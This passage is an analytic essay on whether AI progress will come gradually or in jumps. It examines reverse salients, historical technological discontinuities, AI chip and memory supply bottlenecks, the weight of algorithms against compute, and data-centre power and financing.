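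But gradual progress can have a sudden effect when a part is useless below some threshold. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes an example in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). At the end of the First World War, ocean liners were still the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, after about eighty years of gradual improvement. The aeroplane that the Wright brothers flew in 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for sixteen more years before one could cross nonstop, a distance of about 1,600 miles. By then it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing the ocean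 jumped even though both speed and range had improved gradually.

The last condition for a jump is that no other component lags almost as much as the worst one. If the three components stand at 10, 3 and 2, raising the last to 9 lifts output only from 2 to 3. Electric power in Chicago had this problem because, once the short reach of direct current was overcome, the low load factor still limited the system. When many parts lag, repairing them one at a time gives a long series of modest gains. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology whose components affect one another, and finds that the slowest-improving component determines the whole technology's average rate of improvement in the long run.

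Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy with many weak links in which automation also speeds up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in about 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. These dates aren't very reliable, because the calibration rests on asking ChatGPT which tasks industries automated in which years, a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. The general pattern is more useful than the dates, since it shows that a system with many lagging parts can seem to change little through a long series of repairs, and that the last repair may matter more than all the earlier ones.

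A component can fall far behind the rest of a system in two situations. The stronger parts may improve for reasons unrelated to the system, as aeroplanes did before they could cross an ocean and as iron ships did before anyone had a compass to suit them. Or spending more on the lagging part may not improve it, because nobody knows which critical problem to solve. Outside these situations, if the weakest part sets the output, money spent on the stronger parts is wasted, so a sensible builder would keep the parts roughly level and never have a large gap to close. This is close to Christiano's reason for expecting gradual takeoff.

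### Mollick's argument about AI

In December 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, applied Hughes's idea to AI in *The Shape of AI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He starts from the jagged frontier, a term he and his co-authors had earlier used for AI being excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder to people. Since a system works only as well as its worst component, a single weakness can stop AI from taking over a job even if it is superhuman at the rest. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced an issue of Cochrane medical reviews in two days, work that would take people about twelve years. But it could not email trial investigators for unpublished data, so a human still had to handle some cases.

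AI companies naturally concentrate on whatever is holding their models back. Mollick gives the example of mathematics, where models improved quickly once their weakness had become an obvious barrier. He argues that when a laboratory fixes such a weakness, the whole system can leap forward, so we should expect "many lurches ahead".

His main example is Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. For over a year, language models had been able to read a book and work out what belonged on each slide of a presentation, but they could not draw the slides well, so companies had them write code that built a PowerPoint file. The results were improving but dull. With the new image generator, Google's NotebookLM could make each slide as a single picture, in any style from hand-drawn to 1980s punk.

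The example only partly meets the three conditions. Code could already substitute for good image generation, though not as well, so slides could be made before, but they were worse. This suggests an elasticity of substitution above zero and a smaller jump than the weakest-part rule would give.

Mollick's evidence that the repair was sudden is also weak. He compares a picture of an otter from 2021 with one from 2025 and gives no measurements for the years between, when image generators kept improving. The jump seems more likely to have come from crossing a threshold. A slide with misspelled words is useless, so steady progress in drawing text may have had little effect on presentations until errors became rare.

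Mollick names several other lagging parts. Users could not yet edit the slides, because they were pictures. He also points out that consultants spend much of their time gathering information and winning people's agreement, which better slides do not help with. So there may well have been a jump in making presentations without one in consulting.

There are reasons to expect this to be common. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, lists several separate causes of uneven ability. Developers can train a model on mathematics because they can check the answers, but nobody can check a business strategy until years later. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, some expose the AI to people trying to trick it, and some involve physical work. Repairing one of these would not obviously help with the others. Toner thinks the order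 in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, may matter more than where AI ends up, but she does not conclude that progress will be slow. She also describes the contrary view, that AI able to do AI research would soon repair AI's remaining weaknesses. If that is right, the third condition offers much less protection against a jump.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a related claim, that AI ability arrives in "crashing waves". If it did, models would nearly always succeed on tasks up to a certain length and nearly always fail on longer ones, and a slightly better model would suddenly master a whole band of tasks. The researchers gave 41 language models about 12,000 examples of work, covering more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations, and asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept the results without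 edits. The chance of acceptance fell gradually with task length. It was only about 6.6 percentage points lower, starting from 60%, for a task that takes a person ten times as long. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, success rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

This is good evidence against one big wave across office work up to that date. It is weaker evidence against Mollick's lurches. The survey covered text tasks, so it would have missed a breakthrough in generating slides as images. An average over thousands of tasks can also rise smoothly even if each task goes from impossible to easy overnight, as long as they do so on different dates. And each example went to only five of the 41 models, too few to follow a single task closely over time. Mertens and colleagues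 note that METR's results, mostly on software tasks, show a much steeper fall in success as tasks get longer, which is closer to the crashing-waves picture.

Mollick expects little warning before each jump, which does not quite fit his advice to watch the bottlenecks and ignore the benchmarks. If a lagging part is improving steadily towards a known threshold, someone who measures it can often see the jump coming. Grace makes this point about intercontinental missiles. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic unpowered has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Anyone plotting rocket speeds could have predicted that the record for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump when rockets reached that speed. In December 2025 Mollick named memory, learning on the job and physical action as possible next bottlenecks. That is more useful to a forecaster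 than his slide-deck example, where he identified the obstacle after it had gone.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is the main attempt to find out how often technologies jump. AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have jumped, chose measures it could find historical data for, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record was.

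They recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. If a jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, in a researcher's judgement, they also called it robust. In 38 trends they found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
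| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
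| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and on average such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress. Fifteen trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, progress is often faster after a jump.

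Only some of the ten look like repairs to a lagging part. The telegraphs do, and the flight and the missile crossed thresholds. The *Great Eastern* seems more like an improvement to a part that was not holding anything back. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and when it hit a rock, no American dry dock was large enough to repair it. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Grace suspects that the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, had been feasible for some time before anyone wanted it.

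**The transatlantic telegraph.** Before 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. Both continents already had telegraphs on land, but the ocean crossing was the reverse salient, so faster land lines could do little to speed up the whole journey. The average speed over a route follows the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.5 and each part weighted by its share of the distance. If a third of the route is over land and the telegraph makes that third instantaneous, the average speed rises by only 50%.

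The repair was sudden because a cable that stops halfway across the Atlantic carries no messages. The businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay one, some of which failed outright. On the last attempt, the first telegrams apparently went out less than a day after the ship reached port. All the earlier effort had produced almost no progress on this measure.

The third condition held only for short messages. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the 1858 cable took sixteen hours to carry 98 words, and it failed after six weeks. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The next lagging part was therefore the cable's signalling speed. Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity* puts this at a few words an hour for the first cable and six to eight words a minute for its 1866 successor.

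AI Impacts' jump of 2,085 years is for a message of 140 characters, a length that the researchers admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily. Their *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looked at how much information communications systems could carry and how far, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes the same cable.

Before nuclear weapons, chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, or over 3,000 years under other assumptions about that trend.

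Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes this to physics, and no lagging part in conventional bombs explains it. Nuclear reactions release roughly 100,000 times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so the first bombs could not easily have been weak. A commenter objected that very small nuclear weapons are possible, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. That weakens the argument about minimum size, although the Davy Crockett was still far more powerful for its weight than a chemical bomb.

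AI Impacts thinks the jump came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than from the chain reaction itself. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear pile, however, relies on the chain reaction. A runaway process and a very large reserve of untapped energy are separate reasons for a jump, and AI could have one without the other.

The bomb did depend on a large system. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing the nuclear material, so that material was arguably the project's lagging part. The bomb brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an additional bomb in 1946 cost roughly $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920.

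### Objections to the sampling

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers acknowledge that this skews the results heavily towards large jumps, and describe the frequency they found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

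The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, read about each one, and judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity. He guessed that a closer study would confirm a third of these as large and robust, or 8% of the sample. His sample avoids the worst of the selection problem, but his estimate relies on quick personal judgements. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that their study had covered seven of the technologies Sempere thought likely to have had big jumps, and had confirmed jumps in three. He added that categories as broad as robotics contain many technologies, so finding a jump in one is not very surprising.

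How abrupt an advance looks can depend as much on the choice of trend as on the choice of technology. Warships of the period were growing in size faster than exponentially. If one extrapolates that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of its time instead of 400. The choice of measure matters too. Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while all the other trends averaged 0.7. This is roughly what one would expect if broader measures depend on many parts. But Grace points out that trends in basic physics, which ought to depend on few parts, were not especially prone to jumps.

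A commenter on Sempere's post raised another objection, arguing that almost anything looks continuous to someone who searches enough archives afterwards. On this view, what matters is whether the people who had to respond were surprised.

The study's use of years to measure discontinuities is a further problem for AI. Its two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, had no discontinuities of ten years or more, but that is a very high threshold in such a fast-moving field. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 60 million at once. A one-year jump would let a developer do the same work with a sixth of the compute, but the study would not have counted it.

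## The supply chain for AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months, and serving it to the public takes many more. The factories that make those chips take years to build. This slow construction should keep AI progress fairly steady if progress depends mainly on the supply of chips, but it matters much less if progress depends mainly on better methods.

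### From lithography machine to cluster

The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. Foundries buy these machines and manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has no chip factories and relies on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity at 3 nanometres, one of the two manufacturing generations that AI chips mainly use.

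The foundry produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, supplies the die with a constant flow of data. Packaging joins the two. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the available space. Assemblers then mount the packaged chips in servers, and data-centre operators link thousands of servers into a cluster.

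| Step | Leading firms | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | A year or more per machine |
| Logic dies | TSMC | About three years or more for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three years or more |
| Packaging | TSMC | About eighteen months |
| Servers | Foxconn and other Taiwanese assemblers | Months |
| Clusters | Cloud companies and AI developers | One to three years for a new site |

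The memory figure comes from Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of the research firm TechInsights, as reported in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"* (박, 2026). The other figures are rough, since companies seldom publish lead times and can expand faster inside an existing building than by constructing a new one. TSMC's first factory in Arizona, for example, broke ground in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024.

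If sales of AI computing capacity keep growing at their recent rate of about 2.5 times a year, they will be about sixteen times larger after the three years it takes to open a new memory factory. The factory's owner has to commit the money long before knowing whether that demand will exist.

### How the scarcest part has changed

AI chips were not in short supply in mid-2022. That August, Nvidia took a charge of more than a billion dollars, mostly for inventory and orders it no longer expected to need. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and within months developers were queuing for Nvidia's new H100 chip.

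The shortage of finished chips in 2023 was largely due to a shortage of packaging capacity. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said so in September 2023 and expected the problem to last about a year and a half. His forecast was nearly right, as Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, although logic wafers and HBM had also been in tight supply since 2023.

Memory then became the scarcest part. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%. Spending shares are indirect evidence of scarcity, because newer chips also carry more memory, but the manufacturers' own results also suggest a shortage. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue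 of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 80%, which is extraordinary for a manufacturer. Long-term agreements already covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years, because increasingly complex manufacturing slows the addition of new capacity. By then a lack of electricity was also delaying some data centres.

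### Reverse salients and ordinary shortages

An ordinary shortage can end when a higher price draws existing supply to the buyers who will pay most, but a reverse salient lasts until somebody builds or invents more of the lagging part. One way to tell them apart is by the share of the scarce part that AI companies already use. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. These designers could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging.

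Logic dies look like an ordinary shortage by this test, while packaging comes much closer to a reverse salient in Hughes's sense. TSMC identified the packaging problem in advance and invested in fixing it, and when the shortage eased, memory became the limit. Epoch AI's estimates show roughly steady growth in the supply of AI chips from 2024 onwards, with no visible jump once packaging stopped being the main constraint. Two of the conditions for a jump were missing, because TSMC added capacity gradually and memory supply was not far ahead of packaging capacity.

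Memory is the hardest case. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs more wafers than the same quantity of ordinary memory, because its dies are larger and each stack needs extra processing and testing. When manufacturers shift wafers to HBM, they make less memory for everything else. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) describes the resulting shortages in other industries and warns of overcapacity later. High memory prices have usually led companies to build too many factories.

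Kim thinks AI has changed this cycle, because AI companies have begun to make money and will keep buying. Investors have been less sure. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory shares had stalled by July over fears of oversupply, and by late October SK Hynix's shares were down just over half from their mid-year peak. The company forecasts shortages through 2030, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. Its long-term agreements are better evidence, at least for 2027 and 2028.

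On balance, the memory shortage is an ordinary one that takes unusually long to fix. Making more memory is mostly a matter of building factories and requires no new discovery. Still, designers seem to have been improving the parts of the chip that lagged, which is the kind of effort a reverse salient attracts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure comes from Epoch AI's index of hardware's capacity to run AI models, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

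### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Better hardware accounts for a modest part of this growth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Most of the rest comes from buying more chips. Data centers have had to grow too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

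The leading developers have grown faster than the total. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

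Developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while because they start with a minority of it. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. But if training runs grow fivefold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. If the largest run took 1% of the supply, the largest run six years later would take 64%. Well before then, runs would have to grow more slowly unless chip production accelerated enormously.

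### Memory and the size of models

Chips have also limited the size of the models that developers can afford to offer. A language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, and chips must read many of them from memory for each word fragment it produces. To do this cheaply, an operator keeps the whole model, along with working data for every conversation in progress, in a group of chips joined by very fast links.

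Nvidia's standard H100 server has eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes one byte, and the conversations being processed need as much memory as the model, the server can hold a model of about 320 billion parameters. A later Nvidia system links 72 chips in one rack with about 13 terabytes of memory, enough for more than 6 trillion parameters on the same assumptions. An operator can spread a larger model over several servers or racks, but the slower links between them make the model slower and more expensive to run.

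GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it released it in February 2025, seems to have run into this limit. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $10 for the older GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July. OpenAI never published the model's size, so the link to memory is an inference from the price.

In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score, the model has to produce a great deal of text, so a model that is expensive to run is also expensive to improve this way. Figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, are consistent with this. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 versus 0.902).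 But GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149.

New hardware could therefore produce a jump by crossing a threshold. The 72-chip rack has about twenty times the memory of the eight-chip server, so a model that was impractical on the server may be affordable on the rack. Several things make the jump less abrupt. The racks reach customers over many quarters, and a developer can meanwhile sell a large model at a high price to a few users, as OpenAI did. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, also work in much larger linked groups, so the memory limit did not affect every developer at the same time.

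AI companies have to divide their chips between serving customers and training models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of heaviest use to reduce costs. This raises the load factor, much as Insull raised his by finding customers who would use his generators when they were otherwise idle.

### The case for algorithms

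Anthropic has published the most direct evidence that compute alone does not determine the pace of AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, released its record of pretraining loss since the first Claude model and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

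Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, 机器之心 reports. His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so the run would need roughly 2% of that capacity.

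Anthropic's figures should be treated with caution. "Most" leaves room for exceptions among the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more, and guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. The count for one run may also omit compute that helped indirectly, such as compute used to train a larger model that then wrote training data for a smaller one. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

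Ho and colleagues reached a compatible result a year earlier from public data on many companies' models. Their capability score for frontier models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They combined this trend with figures for training compute to separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better software, and estimated a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an earlier estimate of threefold. Such figures depend a good deal on the choice of models, since a wastefully trained model makes its successors look efficient.

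With training compute growing fivefold a year, a sixfold gain in efficiency would account for about 53% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and a threefold gain for 41%. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithms. "Dominated" is therefore stronger than Ho and colleagues' figures support for the industry as a whole, though it may well be right for Anthropic. If a company stops making its runs larger, the share due to algorithms rises to 100% even if its methods improve no faster than before.

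Algorithms and compute are also less separate than these percentages make them look. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models spending on compute as a cause of algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test ideas. Both compute and METR's time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this means time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so slower growth in compute would slow the growth of time horizons. But the model assumes that software alone cannot produce runaway progress, so it cannot be evidence against that possibility.

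Some methods also help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who compares old and new methods only at the larger scale will credit the algorithm with a gain that also required more compute. Davidson expects the distortion to be small for companies that measure their progress every few months.

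### What slow factories cannot smooth

The physical supply chain greatly smooths growth in the total amount of compute. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year and few chips retire, each quarter's deliveries make up about a fifth of all the chips installed by the end of it. If every supplier doubled its deliveries for one quarter, the installed total would end up about 20% higher than expected, equivalent to only two and a half months of normal growth. A single supplier can increase deliveries that quickly. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. For the whole industry to do the same, memory, packaging and every other input would have to double together. Growth would also slow gradually, because the installed total would still rise by about 80% over the following year if deliveries stopped growing.

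The size of one training run is easier to change. If a run of 10^26 operations takes 2% of a company's chips for three months, the company could make the next run ten times larger by using 20% for the same period. It would have to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments, and enough of those chips would have to be linked together, but it would not have to wait for a factory. Since 2020, the largest training run has grown tenfold about every seventeen months.

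Better methods can also take effect on chips already installed. Developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run, and a more efficient way of serving a model lowers serving costs immediately. Halving the compute needed for training helps a developer's training as much as doubling its chips, and the world's chip supply takes nine months to double. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If the chip supply doubles every nine months, it takes about fourteen months to triple.

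On Ho and colleagues' trend, a threefold gain equals about seven months of ordinary algorithmic progress, so it is not necessarily a discontinuity. It would be one if it arrived all at once and on top of the usual improvements. Even then, capability might rise less than the gain in efficiency suggests. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis which found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Something other than pretraining was presumably limiting the models' scores.

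A large stock of chips can make a sudden gain bigger if the method works best at scale. In Davidson's example, the new design would seem unimportant in a small run, and the fourfold gain would appear only when a developer with enough chips tried it in a large one.

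## Data centres, electric power and investment

AI chips need a building with cooling and a power supply. The companies that train leading AI models have to arrange these years ahead, before they know how much revenue the models will bring in. In this respect AI development looks much like electrification, and the companies' contracts and spending can be used to test whether AI has the system builders and momentum that the theory describes.

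### Who builds the system

Google comes closest to Edison's plan of designing every part to suit the others. It designs its own chips, runs its own data centres, trains its Gemini models in them, and rents capacity to other companies. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion. This fits Hughes's remark that systems absorb their surroundings to remove sources of uncertainty. Unlike Edison and Insull, Google also had a very profitable older business to pay for the new one.

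OpenAI had no such business, so it built its system through alliances. In January 2025, at the White House with President Trump present, it announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and others. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings and Oracle supplied the computing to OpenAI. That October the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI installed AMD's chips. Edison's manufacturing companies also helped to finance their customers, often accepting shares in local lighting companies as part payment for equipment.

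Anthropic has gone furthest in building a system out of other companies' property. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the arrangements disclosed in the company's October 2026 prospectus. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October it also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. It spent years developing software that assigns work to four makes of chip, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. Under a newer programme, Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. The chip company Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

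Anthropic owns very little of this infrastructure. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The owners of the buildings can borrow to construct them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

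Insull bought out his competitors and held a fifty-year franchise for the whole city, so he could decide where to put a station and what to charge. Nobody has that much control over an AI system. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that the three companies might put their own computing needs first. Data centre developers need separate permission for each site from local governments, utilities and state regulators.

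AI has system builders in Hughes's sense, although they coordinate much more than they own. Anthropic, for example, buys its inputs through individually negotiated deals with companies that also invest in it, and few others could get the same terms. Small teams buying standard inputs on open markets would have been evidence against system building. A builder like Anthropic can expand very quickly because it can use other companies' property and credit, but it has less power to keep the system together if one of those companies withdraws.

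### Connecting to the grid

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Earlier in 2026, the IEA had projected 950 for 2030. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the IEA's matching forecast for emissions.

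A thousand terawatt-hours is only about 3% of world electricity demand, so the world is not about to run out of power for AI, but getting enough of it to particular places is difficult. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports the IEA's finding that 93 large AI sites under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain. In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak.

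A developer who wants a grid connection applies to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers there check whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra load, even with one of them out of service. If not, somebody has to design, approve and build new ones, and the developer waits in a queue behind earlier applicants. Many of those applicants will never build anything, but the engineers cannot be sure which. According to O'Sullivan, a data centre takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long.

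The IEA attributes the limits on growth to delayed grid connections and to shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that this equipment includes gas turbines and transformers, whose supply tightened over the previous year.

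Some American developers avoid the queue by generating electricity from gas on site. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains why this is expensive. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and it must also handle sudden changes in demand. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause to exchange results, so the load can change by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site demands. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need 130 to 170 megawatts of generators, whose load factor would be only 59% to 77% even if the data centre ran at full power all year. A grid can share its reserve plant among many customers, which is one reason why large systems displaced private generators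 in Insull's time.

On-site generation may not be quicker either. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so developers who choose on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA checked satellite images and found that only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030.

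Engineers face Edison's copper problem again inside data centres. By 2027, according to the IEA, a refrigerator-sized server rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Operators are therefore moving to high-voltage direct current, and Nvidia's design raises the supply to the racks from 54 volts to 800. For the same power, distance and fractional loss, the higher voltage reduces the copper needed by a factor of about 220.

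Grid connections meet part of the definition of a reverse salient, because people in the industry identified the problem in advance and are working on it. They also meet one of the conditions for a jump, because a half-built power line carries no electricity. For the industry as a whole, though, the effect should be gradual. If 93 sites need 50 gigawatts, the average site accounts for about 1% of the total, and each waits for a different line or substation. Individual sites also tend to open in stages. TeraWulf, Anthropic's prospective landlord in Kentucky, plans to deliver a 401-megawatt campus over two years, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A single developer's computing capacity could still jump when a big campus opens.

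The IEA's projection also implies that the growth of compute will have to slow unless chips become far more efficient. It expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If their computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, it would be almost a hundred times larger by 2030. To stay within the projected electricity use, operators would need to double the computation they get from each unit of electricity every year for five years. The forecast could be too low, and the IEA thinks demand might be higher after 2030.

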